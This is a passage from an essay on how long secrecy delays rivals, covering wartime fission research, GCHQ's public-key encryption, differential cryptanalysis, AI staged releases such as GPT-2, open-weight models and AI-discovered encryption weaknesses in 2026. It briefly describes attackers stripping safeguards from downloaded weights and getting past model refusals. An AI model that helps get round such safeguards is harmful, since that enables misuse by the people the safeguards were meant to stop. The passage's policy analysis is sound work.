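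German scientists had the same journals but did not draw Flerov's conclusion. In 1945 the British held ten of them at Farm Hall and secretly recorded their conversations. Otto Hahn, who had co-discovered fission, remarked that he had seen no British or American paper on it since January 1940, but he seems to have thought about this only after Hiroshima. Wellerstein finds that the Germans believed they were ahead of everyone else and so had little reason to check. In February 1945 someone in Germany was still asking a supposed agent in the United States, who was controlled by the FBI, where the Americans were making heavy water. Whoever wrote the question evidently did not know that the large American reactors used graphite.

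Groves apparently worried about what silence might reveal. His biographer Stan Norris, in a comment on Wellerstein's article, writes that American officials captured some German agents in 1944 and wanted them to report that the United States was doing no atomic research. Groves overruled the officials and had the agents report some minor work at a few universities, because he thought Berlin would find a small programme more believable than none.

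Researchers who stop publishing can reveal that their work has become secret, but only if someone was following their papers. A field that has always been secret has no such break in publication.

### Espionage

Spies bypass publication rules. According to a Wilson Center document on the Soviet project, Stalin started a small weapons programme in late 1942 or early 1943, prompted by his scientists and by intelligence reports on British and American work. Igor Kurchatov, the physicist in charge, knew how far the work abroad had advanced but still had to plead with the secret police chief, Lavrenty Beria, for more support.

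The United States tested its first atomic bomb in July 1945, and the Soviet Union tested its own on 29 August 1949. Soviet scientists used stolen information, so the four-year gap is weak evidence of how long secrecy alone would have delayed them.

Espionage also helps only if the information reaches someone who can use it. Heisenberg recalled that about a year before Hiroshima, an official asked him whether the Americans could drop a uranium bomb on Dresden. In one version of the story he answered no, and in another he said it was absolutely possible.

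### The Nth Country Experiment

By the early 1960s, American officials feared that many more countries would build nuclear weapons. The Lawrence Radiation Laboratory in Livermore, California, which designed such weapons, decided to find out how much keeping the designs secret still helped to prevent this. The National Security Archive (2025) has published the declassified parts of the record.

In spring 1964 the laboratory gave the task to two physicists with new doctorates, David Dobson and David Pipkorn. Robert Selden joined them in March 1965, and Pipkorn left the following year. They had to design a weapon that would give a small country "a significant effect on their foreign relations". They could read anything in the open literature and use the laboratory's computers for unclassified calculations, but they had to avoid classified information. They and their supervising committee communicated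 only in writing, so that nobody's expression could give away an answer. Each of them nevertheless received a security clearance, because American law would treat any design they produced as classified from the moment it was created.

The laboratory expected the work to take a year. Dobson and Selden finished their final draft in December 1966, after about three person-years of effort. Weapons experts assessed the design and told them it would have worked, with an explosion about the size of Hiroshima's. This makes the experiment better evidence than the Pennsylvania seminars of 1945, whose participants never learned how good their guesses were.

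After about nineteen years of secrecy, two or three people could therefore work out what was missing from the public literature in less than three years. Unlike the wartime scientists at Los Alamos, they knew for certain that a bomb could be built. They could also read a large amount of research on explosives, shock waves and reactors that scientists had published since 1945 for other purposes. A weapon's design can become easier to work out as researchers in neighbouring fields publish their results, even if officials keep the design itself secret.

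But James Frank, the weapons designer who edited the report, placed the three in the top quarter of Americans with doctorates in physics and doubted that just any three physicists could have done it. They also did not have to make anything. The report estimated that plants to produce the bomb material would cost about $60 million, plus $10 million a year and several hundred staff to run them.

### Public-key encryption at GCHQ

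Cryptographers need no such plants, so their secrets are a cleaner test of how long secrecy delays others. In January 1970 James Ellis wrote a secret report on what he called "non-secret encryption" while working at GCHQ, the British agency that intercepts foreign communications and protects the government's own. He removed the need for a shared secret key by letting the recipient take part in the encryption.

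In Ellis, in *The history of Non-Secret Encryption*, he explains his proof with three enormous look-up tables, which an eavesdropper may also have:

1. The recipient picks a random number *k*, looks it up in the first table and sends the sender the entry, *x*.
2. The sender looks up *x* and the message in the second table and sends back the entry, *z*.
3. The recipient looks up *z* and *k* in the third table and finds the message.

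If the tables are large and irregular enough, nobody can work out *k* from *x*. This showed that the scheme was possible, but the tables would be far too big to use.

GCHQ took almost four years to find a practical version of non-secret encryption. Clifford Cocks's *A Note on 'Non-Secret Encryption'*, dated 20 November 1973, describes what is essentially RSA, with the exponent *e* set equal to *N*. A couple of months later his colleague Malcolm Williamson proposed another method, and later a simpler one. In the simpler method, two people agree on a number *x* and a modulus *q*, then one picks a secret number *a* and the other picks a secret number *b*. They exchange the remainders of *x*ᵃ and *x*ᵇ after division by *q*, and each raises the remainder they receive to their own secret power. Dividing by *q* again leaves both with the remainder of *x*ᵃᵇ, which they can use as a key. Williamson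 did not write this up until August 1976. Diffie and Hellman published almost the same method that November.

Public researchers reached Ellis's idea about six years after he did. Rivest, Shamir and Adleman described Cocks's method in April 1977, three years and five months after Cocks. For Williamson's simpler method, the gap was between three months and just under three years. These dates come from the agency's own papers, but Schneier reported in *The Secret Story of Nonsecret Encryption* that experts considered its claims valid. NSA's *Clifford Cocks, James Ellis, and Malcolm Williamson* also credits GCHQ with coming first.

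Secrecy may have slowed GCHQ down more than anyone else. For more than three years, nobody who knew of Ellis's idea found a way to make it work. Yet Cocks and Williamson each found a method less than an hour after hearing of it, according to Singh in *Unsung Heroes of Cryptography*. Rivest, Shamir and Adleman found their method about a year after Diffie and Hellman first raised the possibility in print. Merkle and Hellman soon published another scheme, based on a different problem, which Ellis says GCHQ had not anticipated, though it proved weak. The Irish Times' *Crypto Wars* recounts that when Ellis met Diffie in 1982, he told him, "you did more with it than we did", without revealing what GCHQ had done.

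GCHQ kept its invention of public-key cryptography secret for two decades after secrecy had stopped protecting anything. It was about to announce the work in 1987, but the publication of *Spycatcher* embarrassed officials and made them cautious. Cocks announced it on 18 December 1997, a month after Ellis's death.

### Differential cryptanalysis

The longest delay concerns *differential cryptanalysis*, the secret attack that IBM and the NSA had strengthened the Data Encryption Standard (DES) to resist. DES scrambles a message in sixteen rounds, combining it with part of the key in each. An attacker who doesn't know the key can't trace a single message far through the rounds, so the attacker instead has the target encrypt two messages that differ in a chosen way. Both are combined with the same key bits, which cancel out when the attacker compares the pair, leaving only the difference. A given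 starting difference leads to some later differences more often than others, so the attacker can work out parts of the key by having many pairs encrypted and looking for the likely patterns.

Coppersmith (1994) reports in *The Data Encryption Standard (DES) and its strength against attacks* that he and his colleagues at IBM knew about differential cryptanalysis by 1974. After discussions with the NSA, IBM kept the reasons for its design secret because they would have revealed the technique, which worked against many ciphers. Outsiders suspected that IBM was hiding a weakness in DES, but the undisclosed design criteria had strengthened the cipher against this attack.

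Withholding the method in 1974 delayed its publication by sixteen years, and then several people arrived at it almost together. Bert den Boer used some of the ideas in 1988 to break NTT's FEAL cipher. In 1989 Adi Shamir demonstrated an attack on a shortened version of DES but did not explain how it worked. Sean Murphy published the method in 1990, and papers by Shamir and Eli Biham soon followed. Withholding it in 1989 would therefore have delayed publication by about a year.

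Part of the explanation may be that DES resisted the attack so well. Even with Biham and Shamir's improvements, breaking DES takes about 2⁴⁷ messages chosen by the attacker, which Coppersmith considered infeasible. Someone experimenting on DES would have seen little sign that the method was powerful. Biham and Shamir (1993), in *Differential Cryptanalysis of the Data Encryption Standard*, credit FEAL with motivating the first version of their attack, and FEAL did not exist in the 1970s.

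The delay also affected defenders. Biham and Shamir found that almost any change to the structure of DES made it much weaker, and that a personal computer could break an eight-round version in two minutes. Their method also worked against versions of five other ciphers and two *hash functions*, which reduce a file to a short fingerprint. The designers of FEAL had described their cipher as better than DES in several respects, but they could not have tested it properly against an attack they had never heard of. So *L* was long, but *D*, the delay to defenders, was just as long for everyone outside IBM and the intelligence agencies.

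### Which secrets lasted

| What people kept secret | Date of the secret finding | When others reached it | Gap | What the gap shows |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A reactor could work with the right moderator | June 1939 to February 1940 | Same period, in four countries | Eight months at most | Groups with the same facts drew the same conclusion |
| Carbon's low absorption | April 1940 | Hanle found boron in German graphite, April 1941 | One year | Pure material mattered more than the figure |
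| American fission research | June 1940 | Flerov, 1942 | About two years | Missing papers can reveal that a programme exists |
| A working atomic bomb | July 1945 | Soviet test, August 1949 | Four years | Building took years even with stolen information |
| Design of an atomic bomb | 1945 | Livermore physicists, 1964–1966 | Under three years of work | Public research had made the design easier to find |
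| Idea of public-key encryption | January 1970 | Diffie and Hellman, 1976 | Six years | Few people had asked the question |
| Cocks's version of RSA | November 1973 | Rivest, Shamir and Adleman, April 1977 | Three years and five months | A published idea led quickly to a method |
| Williamson's simpler key exchange | Between 1974 and August 1976 | Diffie and Hellman, November 1976 | Three months to under three years | Two groups were close together |
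| Differential cryptanalysis | 1974 | Murphy, then Biham and Shamir, 1990 | Sixteen years | Outsiders lacked a reason to look |

Delays were short when several capable groups were already working on the same question from the same published facts. In AI, for example, students rebuilt GPT-2 within months, and two companies separately found weaknesses in encryption in 2026. Delays were longer when hardly anyone outside was working on the problem, or when those who were had no hint that there was something to find. Even in 1982, open cryptography had only a few dozen researchers. The chance that others will get the knowledge without publication, which Shevlane and Dafoe call counterfactual possession, can change quickly as a field grows.

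Knowing that something is possible helps people find it sooner, because they stop wondering whether to try. When the scientists at Farm Hall first heard about Hiroshima, Heisenberg thought the bomb had nothing to do with uranium. After an official radio announcement convinced them, they worked out fairly quickly how the bomb had probably been made, though they remained confused about some of the details. But this knowledge helps only people with the right skills, judging by the years that passed between Ellis's report and Cocks's note.

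Building a weapon also takes knowledge that people have but have not put into words, which Physics Today's *Learning to build the bomb* calls *tacit knowledge*. In The Independent, Donald MacKenzie and Graham Spinardi write that the physicist Eugene Wigner advised Edward Teller not to join Los Alamos because designing the bomb would be too easy. The laboratory eventually needed several thousand staff, many of them to work on engineering problems that the physicists had underestimated.

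The time a rival takes to build a nuclear weapon overstates the delay caused by secrecy, because the rival would have spent many of those years building factories anyway. A new cipher needs little more than a computer, so secrecy about codes can delay use for nearly as long as it delays knowledge. The gaps in cryptography are therefore the better estimates of *L*.

Those gaps end at the date of publication, but a foreign intelligence agency could have made the same discovery years earlier and kept it secret, as GCHQ did. If so, secrecy delayed academics and companies for longer than it delayed the rivals the NSA was most worried about.

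The sample is also biased in the other direction, because it leaves out secrets that nobody has rediscovered, and some of those may have delayed others the longest. Historians can date a secret only after somebody reveals it, and most of the people who revealed the secrets here did so because outsiders had already found them. When Coppersmith told Biham and Shamir that IBM had known their attack since 1974, they asked whether it was the strongest one his team had known, and he refused to say.

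## Staged release: artificial intelligence, 2016–2026

The founders of OpenAI were discussing how to become less open within a month of announcing their new laboratory in December 2015. On 2 January 2016 Demis Hassabis, who ran the rival laboratory DeepMind, wrote to Elon Musk, one of the founders, that giving AI research away might increase the danger to the world. He linked to a blog post on the subject, which another founder, Ilya Sutskever, summarised the same day: if AI suddenly began to improve very fast, and safe AI was harder to build than unsafe AI, published research would help an unscrupulous group with enough computers to build the unsafe kind.

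Sutskever thought that as OpenAI got closer to building AI, "it will make sense to start being less open", and that the laboratory could share the benefits without sharing the science. For the time being he still wanted to share everything, "for recruitment purposes", and Musk replied, "Yup."

After Musk sued the company, OpenAI (2024) quoted this exchange to show that he had agreed. In the body of its post, it left out the words about recruitment. Those words appear in Internal Tech Emails' *Steve Jobs and hiring* (2026), which reproduces the emails from the court record.

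In his 2017 paper on openness, Bostrom explained why an AI developer might be open at first and close later. A developer that needs six more months to make a finished AI system safe can take them if it has a long lead, but if its rivals have the same code, it may lose the lead to someone less careful. Talented young researchers want to publish because it builds their reputations, so a company that hopes to hire them has a selfish reason to be open. Bostrom also saw a danger in secrecy, since openness makes it harder for a small group to keep the benefits of AI for itself, which Musk had given as a reason for founding OpenAI.

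*The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Brundage, Avin and colleagues, 2018) suggested ways to share less. Researchers could assess a paper's risks before publishing it, or share some results only with trusted organisations. Companies could let customers use a model on the company's own computers without giving them a copy. The 26 authors, several of them from OpenAI, doubted that withholding code would stop well-funded attackers, who could steal it. They also warned developers not to use worries about misuse as an excuse for secrecy when the real motive was "corporate competitiveness", and wanted anyone adopting such restrictions to explain the reasons publicly.

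OpenAI's charter followed in April 2018. OpenAI was still publishing most of its research, but it expected that "safety and security concerns will reduce our traditional publishing in the future" and that sharing research on safety, policy and standards would become more important. The charter did not specify how dangerous a result would have to be before OpenAI withheld it, or mention competition as a reason to publish less.

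### GPT-2

Ten months later OpenAI withheld a model for the first time. The model, GPT-2, writes text by repeatedly predicting the next word. Its largest version has 1.5 billion parameters, the numbers that training adjusts, and learned from 8 million web pages. OpenAI's *Better language models and their implications* (2019) announced GPT-2 on 14 February. The company published a technical paper and a much smaller version of the model, but kept back the full model, the training code and the data.

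OpenAI's stated reason was that people might use the model to produce "deceptive, biased, or abusive language at scale" for fake news, impersonation, abuse on social media and spam. It quoted its charter and called the decision an experiment. It admitted that some researchers could reproduce the model. It hoped only to limit how many did so at first and to give others time to discuss the consequences.

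*Some thoughts on zero-day threats in AI, and OpenAI's GPT-2* (Howard, 2019) reported that academics who worked on language had reacted mostly negatively to OpenAI's decision to withhold the full model. Some said that the model was nothing special, or that OpenAI was withholding it to attract press attention. EFF, the civil liberties group, took no position on whether OpenAI should have withheld the model, but criticised the company for hinting at dangers without giving evidence. Others defended the decision. *OpenAI Shouldn't Release Their Full Language Model*, published in The Gradient, argued that AI research could not progress sustainably unless developers considered misuse.

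In February OpenAI had promised only to discuss its strategy again in six months. In May it introduced "staged release", which MIT Technology Review described as a revision of OpenAI's earlier stance. By November *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues, 2019) was describing staged release as if OpenAI had chosen it from the start. The table uses the paper's model sizes, which are slightly higher than those OpenAI first gave.

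| 2019 | What OpenAI released | What others did |
|---|---|---|
| February | 124 million parameters | |
| May | 355 million parameters, and sample text from all four versions | University of Washington researchers described Grover |
| August | 774 million parameters | Brown University students released their own model with 1.5 billion |
| November | 1.5 billion parameters | |

Between releases, four research institutions studied the larger versions under contract. They had to send OpenAI any paper 30 days before submitting it to a publisher, and needed the company's approval to publish, which it could refuse only on safety grounds. These terms were stricter than the NSA's voluntary scheme of the 1980s, under which authors could ignore the agency's advice.

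The partners' results were mixed. Researchers at the Middlebury Institute of International Studies showed that extremists could train GPT-2 further to write propaganda for their cause. At Cornell University, people rated the credibility of text from different versions of the model. The 355-million-parameter version scored 6.07 out of 10, the 774-million version 6.72 and the full model 6.91. OpenAI released the full model partly because it was only slightly more credible than the 774-million version, which was already public.

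### Copies of GPT-2

In August 2019 two master's students at Brown, Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen, released a copy of GPT-2, the model that OpenAI was still withholding. *OpenGPT-2*, which they wrote with colleagues, says that the two had no previous experience with language models. They adapted the code for Grover and rebuilt the missing dataset by collecting web pages that Reddit users had recommended. Training used about $50,000 of cloud computing, which Google provided. They said they had tried several times to reach GPT-2's developers about technical details, without success.

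OpenAI's secrecy about the full model therefore lasted about six months. OpenAI reported that by August more than five groups had told it they had replicated GPT-2, and that none had yet released a full-size version. Connor Leahy, a student at the Technical University of Munich, had planned to publish his replication but changed his mind after talking to other researchers. Most of the groups cooperated, but one release was enough to make the model available to everyone, just as Joliot's refusal was enough to end the 1939 agreement on fission.

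By withholding the data, OpenAI also prompted the students to create a public substitute. People were still downloading this substitute nearly 500,000 times a month in 2023, according to Brown University's *Four years later, AI language dataset created by Brown graduate students* (2023). Replication became cheaper too. Willison (2024) described a program that could train a model like the smallest GPT-2 from scratch in 90 minutes for about $20.

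In The Gradient's *Why We Released Grover*, Rowan Zellers, from the team behind the fake-news generator and detector, argued against OpenAI's approach. He wrote that Grover could not yet produce convincing full-length news without a lot of human help, and that a serious propagandist could easily find the $35,000 it cost to train the largest version and would probably train something bigger. He also argued that defenders needed the model itself, because the best generator also made the best detector. Grover recognised its own articles with 92–97% accuracy and GPT-2's with 96%.

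The two releases were more alike than the arguments behind them. The Washington team published its smaller models and gave the largest to more than 30 research groups that applied. Zellers was uncomfortable that his team had made up the application rules by itself. Some months later the team released the largest model to everyone because other large models were public by then, according to a copy of its documentation on ecosyste.ms.

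### What OpenAI concluded

When OpenAI released the full model in November, it said it had seen "no strong evidence of misuse so far". Solaiman and colleagues had watched online forums where people organise harassment and disinformation. They found some talk of misusing GPT-2, mostly among people with little technical skill, and it had declined by mid-May. They attributed the talk to press coverage of the original announcement. If they were right, OpenAI's warning had created an attention hazard, though apparently a harmless one.

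This is reasonable evidence that amateurs were not waiting to misuse the model. We can learn little from it about skilled attackers. OpenAI said it could not monitor them well, and several governments had experimented with such models. We also can't conclude that the delay prevented anything, because nobody knows what the same people would have done with the full model in February.

In *Our principles*, Sam Altman (2026), OpenAI's chief executive, called the fear about GPT-2 "a misplaced worry", but credited it with leading OpenAI to "iterative deployment", the practice of releasing successive systems so that society can adjust to each one. Altman has an interest in this conclusion, since iterative deployment also means selling each new model. Jack Clark, who had worked on the GPT-2 release and later co-founded Anthropic, drew a more cautious lesson, warning against using imagined future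 risks to justify present policies (quoted in Willison, 2024).

GPT-2 was a poor test of whether secrecy prevents harm, because the model was probably not very harmful. Its release did show that a company could publish a model in stages and learn something between them, and that outsiders could catch up in less time than the full release took.

### What researchers wanted to share

In September and October 2019, shortly before OpenAI released the full GPT-2, Zhang, Anderljung and colleagues asked machine-learning researchers about publication for *Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2021). They contacted 3,030 people who had published at two leading conferences, and 524 of them (17%) answered at least part of the survey.

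Fifty-nine percent of respondents agreed that research institutions should review work that might cause harm before publishing it (20% strongly and 39% somewhat). The question defined review as a serious discussion of the ethics of publication, which is much milder than the veto OpenAI held over its partners' papers. Respondents who knew more about AI safety, or gave it higher priority, were more likely to agree.

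Of the researchers surveyed, 84% said authors must always share a general description of their methods, but only 22% said they must always share the trained model. Answers from universities and companies did not differ significantly. By this standard OpenAI had behaved quite conventionally with GPT-2, since it had published the method and withheld the model.

The response rate was low, and respondents had fewer citations on average and were more likely to be academics than non-respondents. Still, in 2020 NeurIPS, a large conference, adopted a form of review. It required authors to describe the wider effects of their work, and it rejected four papers on ethical grounds after consulting advisers.

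### From withholding models to withholding methods

In 2020 OpenAI began selling access to GPT-3, GPT-2's successor, while keeping the model on its own servers. It said that sales would pay for research and that it could cut off customers who misused the model. Brundage and colleagues had suggested this central-access arrangement two years earlier.

Companies that planned to release a model's weights later had less control over the timing. In 2022 Stability AI let people use its image generator, Stable Diffusion, on a server and planned to release the weights afterwards. Someone leaked them 12 days later, according to *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023).

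In March 2023 OpenAI withheld the technical details of GPT-4 as well as the model itself. Its *GPT-4 Technical Report* described what the model could do but not its size, design, training data, training method or the computing power behind it. The company cited "the competitive landscape and the safety implications of large-scale models". That month Sutskever told The Verge that safety was not yet as important a reason as competition but would become more important, and that OpenAI had been wrong to share its research so openly in the past.

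In the survey, 84% of researchers had said that authors must always share the general method. A reader of the GPT-2 paper could try to build the model, as the Brown students did, but the GPT-4 report gave no method to follow.

Google DeepMind, which Hassabis leads, also began publishing more cautiously. In April 2025 the Financial Times reported, in *DeepMind slows down research releases to keep competitive edge in AI race*, that the company had tightened internal review and was holding back "strategic" papers on generative AI for six months. The newspaper's sources were current and former researchers. One could not imagine the company now publishing its work on the transformer, the design that Google researchers described in 2017 and that GPT-2 and its successors use. The new rules were reportedly mainly commercial in purpose, although Hassabis had warned Musk about openness on safety grounds.

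Anthropic restricted who could use its most capable models, including Claude Mythos Preview. Partners got early access to that model in April 2026 and, unlike the groups that studied GPT-2, were supposed to use it to repair their own software before attackers had one as capable.

On 30 November 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the company had paused general release of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improved. It had also delayed training its next model by at least six weeks, though Amodei said no incident had prompted the delay. As an experiment, it would wait 14 days before using each new frontier model in its own research on making AI more capable.

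### Safety or profit?

All these companies sell AI, so each can gain from keeping information secret for safety reasons. The table compares four restrictions by who would benefit most from disclosure, what the restriction cost the company in sales, and when it was due to end.

| Restriction | Who would gain most from disclosure | Sales given up | End of the restriction |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2's larger models, 2019 | People who could not train their own | None; OpenAI was not selling it | After nine months |
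| GPT-4's design and training, 2023 | Rival developers | None; OpenAI sold access | No date |
| DeepMind's "strategic" papers, 2025 | Rival developers | None | Six months |
| General release of Anthropic's new models, 2026 | Customers, and anyone who would misuse the models | Sales to the general public | When Anthropic thinks its filters are good enough |

On this evidence, the safety explanation is most convincing for GPT-2 and Anthropic's pause, and least convincing for OpenAI's secrecy about GPT-4's size. Knowing how many parameters a model has does not help a criminal commit fraud, but it may tell a competitor a good deal. By 2024 anyone could download models about as good as the original GPT-4, so preventing misuse was no longer a good reason to withhold the details, but OpenAI still did not publish them.

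But safety can also be a reason to keep secrets from competitors. If the danger is a race in which careless developers overtake careful ones, as Bostrom feared, a careful developer should want to keep its rivals behind. A company that believes this would withhold the same papers as one that only wants profits, but it would use its lead differently. Bostrom wanted the developer to have a lead so that it could stop and make its system safe, so a developer that never slows down is not using secrecy for the purpose that justified it.

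Anthropic's delay in training and its 14-day wait are better evidence about its motives than anything it has withheld, because a company interested only in staying ahead would have little reason to delay its own work. Both delays are still small. *Reacting to Dario's 'We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2'* (2026), by forecasters at the AI Futures Project, estimated that the delay in training would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days.

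Some of the evidence that critics cite is harder to interpret. In April 2025 OpenAI said it might adjust its safety requirements if a rival released a high-risk system. In a LinkedIn post reported by Fortune (2025), the critic Gary Marcus wrote that competition really governed such decisions. He may be right, but withholding a dangerous system protects people less once a rival has released a similar one. Under Shevlane and Dafoe's idea of counterfactual possession, even a company with no interest in money should make some adjustment. Outsiders would need to see whether OpenAI dropped only the precautions that the rival's release had made pointless.

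Fortune (2026) also reported that OpenAI had removed the word "safely" from the mission statement in its tax filing as it restructured to give investors a larger role. The new wording is nearly identical to the mission sentence in OpenAI's 2018 charter, which also lacked the word. The change is therefore little evidence of why the company withholds research.

The 2016 emails are more informative. In them, Sutskever privately argued for closing on safety grounds when OpenAI had no product to protect, so the company did not invent that argument later to excuse commercial secrecy. The self-interested reason he gave was for staying open. But OpenAI already had rivals in 2016, and a sincere argument can become convenient later.

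Openness can also be profitable. *Openness in AI and downstream governance* (2025) describes how leading companies release models to spread their technical standards and get other firms to use their infrastructure. *Reimagining Open Source and Openness in AI* (2026) treats the choice between open and closed as a strategic one that depends partly on business models and regulation. So a commercial motive does not by itself discredit either choice.

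A developer's motive would matter less if someone independent made the release decisions. *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021) proposed a neutral "staged release board" to choose who gets early access to a model. Testers who depend on the developer for access may be afraid to publish unflattering results. According to OpenAI (2025), a committee of its board can delay a major release until the committee is satisfied about safety. Such a committee can overrule managers, but outsiders still have to trust it. The campaign group Not For Private Gain (2026) writes that the committee "supposedly" has the power to halt a release.

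### The case for open weights

Many developers think companies should release the weights of their models. *Towards a Framework for Openness in Foundation Models* (2024) lists the benefits that supporters expect, including reproducible research, education, a community of developers and public scrutiny that finds flaws. Researchers can examine an open model directly, and its owner cannot cut them off for criticising it. Users can run it without sending their data to anyone. Open models also weaken the hold of a few large companies. The growing power of these companies is a danger, and restricting openness can make it worse.

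Zellers's argument about defence also still applies. A small security team that does not qualify for access to a restricted model can download an open one and look for flaws in its own software.

The main objection is that nobody can take weights back, even when a developer releases open models in stages, from weaker to stronger. A company that hosts a model can watch for misuse, improve its filters, ban a user or withdraw the model. But once people have downloaded the weights, they can remove the safeguards and pass the altered model on.

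In July 2024 the US National Telecommunications and Information Administration advised against restricting open weights for the time being. Its report, *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights*, examined how much danger open weights add to what people can already do with closed models and other technology. The agency found too little evidence either to justify restrictions or to rule them out for the future, and recommended that the government monitor the risks and prepare to act if they grew. The advice was sensible for 2024, but it depended on what models could do then, and they have since become far better at finding and exploiting software flaws.

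American policy has nevertheless continued to favour openness, which the White House made a strategic priority in its 2025 AI Action Plan. Many businesses now use open models, the best of which are Chinese and trail the best closed models by some months. An American rule against open weights would not stop Chinese companies from releasing theirs, much as American export rules did not stop foreign firms from selling encryption. Keeping a model closed therefore delays public access to similar abilities by months, which is useful if defenders repair their systems in that time.

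The Chinese company Moonshot tried to make an open model safer by removing material about cyberattacks from its training, The Next Web reported in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (2026). This lowered the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5% to 81%. Moonshot launched the model on 23 October 2026 and published the weights on 4 November. A month later, according to Sebastian Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026), the model led the open models on an index from the testing firm Artificial Analysis, so the removal had not made it uncompetitive.

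The model was still much better at hacking than its predecessor, scoring 81% against 33%. It would have scored 90.5% without the removal, so Moonshot gave up about a sixth of the improvement. Much of hacking is ordinary programming and reasoning, which a developer cannot remove without ruining the model for everyone else. Defenders who use the model also lose whatever skill attackers lose.

Removing knowledge from a model has an advantage over training it to refuse, because an attacker who gets past a refusal can still use what the model knows. An attacker has to get removed knowledge from another source, but anyone with the weights, suitable data and enough computing power can try to train it back in. Moonshot's method is therefore most likely to hinder people who can run a model but not retrain one, and will do little against a capable state.

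## Private notice to government: encryption weaknesses found by AI in 2026

Staged release controls who can use a model. In 2026 AI companies also had to decide what to do with their models' discoveries, because the models had begun to find weaknesses in encryption. Over about four months, the companies told the public less about each new discovery.

| Date | What the models found | Effect on encryption in use | What the public learned |
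|---|---|---|---|
| 28 July | Attacks on the HAWK signature scheme and a reduced version of the AES cipher | None | Both attacks in full |
| 30 November | A quantum attack on some lattice problems | None in practice, but less long-term confidence in two standards | The results, with an assessment by outside cryptographers |
| 2–5 December | Weaknesses in some encryption that protects the internet | Real, though officials see no immediate danger | Only that the weaknesses exist |

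The findings also became more dangerous in that order. *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026) reports that the companies had been discussing encryption privately with the Trump administration since the summer. If so, Anthropic was probably already keeping some findings secret when it published others in November. It seems to have been more secretive about the more dangerous findings, as the argument for tightening recommends.

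### Attacks published in full

HAWK is a proposed scheme for digital signatures, which show who sent a message or wrote a program. It was designed to resist quantum computers. By July it was partway to becoming a standard, but nobody was using it yet. Anthropic's model Claude Mythos found a way to recover HAWK's keys with less work than expected.

Green (2026), in *Some thoughts about Anthropic’s new cryptanalysis results*, explains that the attack roughly halves HAWK's bits of security. For a scheme with 128 bits, that would cut the work from about 2¹²⁸ steps to about 2⁶⁴. Doubling the size of the keys would restore the lost security but make HAWK less efficient, and efficiency was its main attraction. The attack took a few hours against a deliberately weakened version that the designers had offered as a challenge.

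The other attack was on a reduced version of AES, the standard cipher for encrypting data in bulk. Like DES, AES scrambles data in rounds. Cryptographers often attack versions with fewer rounds to measure the full cipher's safety margin, and such attacks do not break the full cipher.

Publishing these results was an easy decision. Attackers gained nothing they could use, and standards bodies learned about HAWK's weakness before adopting it. But Green was concerned that the HAWK attack needed no fundamentally new mathematics. The model extended tools that specialists already knew. Other companies' models could presumably do the same, so a company that keeps such a result secret may not be the only one to have it for long.

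### Two weeks' notice to cryptographers

Anthropic's next results concerned standards that people had already begun to adopt. On 16 November it sent the results to several members of the new Cryptography Incident Review Group (CIRG). The group's 21 cryptographers advise researchers on how to disclose an advance and alert the people it affects, according to GeekRadar's *Why 21 cryptographers put their names on a disclosure group* (2026). *Feds* (Matishak and Martin, 2026) reports that Anthropic also told the US government before publishing.

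The results were about lattices, which are regular grids of points, here in hundreds of dimensions. Some problems about these grids are easy to solve with the right key and extremely hard without it. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which sets American civilian encryption standards, chose lattices for two of its post-quantum standards, ML-KEM for agreeing on keys and ML-DSA for signatures. Both use lattices with extra algebraic structure, which makes the standards more efficient but may give attackers more to exploit.

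Anthropic found a new way to attack some of these structured problems with a quantum computer. Its running time is *quasi-polynomial*, meaning that as problems get larger, the work grows far more slowly than for the attacks people knew before. At the sizes in use, however, the new attack is much slower than the old ones. Two invented formulas show how both can be true:

| Size of problem, *n* | Old attack: 2 to the power *n*/10 | New attack: 2 to the power (log₂ *n*)³ |
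|---|---|---|
| 1,024 | About 2¹⁰² steps | 2¹⁰⁰⁰ steps |
| 1,048,576 | About 2¹⁰⁴⁸⁵⁸ steps | 2⁸⁰⁰⁰ steps |

The new attack outperforms existing attacks only on problems far larger than anyone uses. But it means that larger keys add less protection against quantum computers than people had thought.

CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic's Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026), published with the results on 30 November, called the scale of the attack "galactic". The group expected researchers to improve the attack soon, but did not know whether the improvements would make the standards any easier to break. It advised people to keep moving to post-quantum cryptography, because a far smaller quantum computer could break the systems they use now. It also recommended combining two schemes based on different mathematics, so that one discovery could not defeat both.

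Two weeks' notice gave the public an independent assessment on the same day as the claims. But the preparations also fed rumours, as Knodel (2026) recounts in *How to Respond Not if but When Encryption Algorithms Are Put to*. On 26 November *Nature* speculated about a potentially devastating breakthrough. Then a cryptic post on X pointed readers to CIRG's new website, which listed eminent cryptographers and promised a statement. When the committee appeared, people inferred a catastrophe, much as Flerov had inferred a secret programme from missing papers in 1942.

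Knodel thinks everyone should have waited for the announcement. The rumours were wrong about the lattice results, but people were right to suspect that they had not heard everything. Two days after Anthropic published those results, the government confirmed that companies had found something else.

### The warnings of December

On 2 December the NSA urged everyone who owns, runs or supplies national security systems, the government's most sensitive networks, to immediately speed up the move to post-quantum cryptography. It said AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting "some cryptographic systems currently in use" (quoted in Tsai, 2026, *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory*). The same day, the NSA and two other federal cybersecurity offices said in a joint statement that the advances did not present "an immediate and widespread threat". Eight companies, including Apple, Google,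 Microsoft, Anthropic and OpenAI, backed the faster move, according to *Tech Giants Unite Behind US Warning Over Quantum Encryption Threat* (Paoletto).

On 3 December British officials confirmed that there was an undisclosed discovery about encryption in use but said there was no immediate threat, according to a report in The Register that Tsai quotes. That afternoon NIST (2026) said it had assessed the results Anthropic had reported and remained confident in its post-quantum standards. Soghoian (2026), in *Silence at NIST, Panic on X*, points out that NIST's statement seems to refer to the published lattice results and doesn't address the secret ones.

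Two days later the companies gave their own account in a joint statement that Anthropic (2026) published. While testing unreleased models, researchers at Anthropic and OpenAI had separately found weaknesses in the mathematics behind some of the encryption that protects the internet. They had promptly told the US government and consulted it closely on "what to disclose and when". The weaknesses did not affect NIST's post-quantum standards and were unrelated to the lattice results. The companies would not publish their methods or say exactly when they had found the weaknesses.

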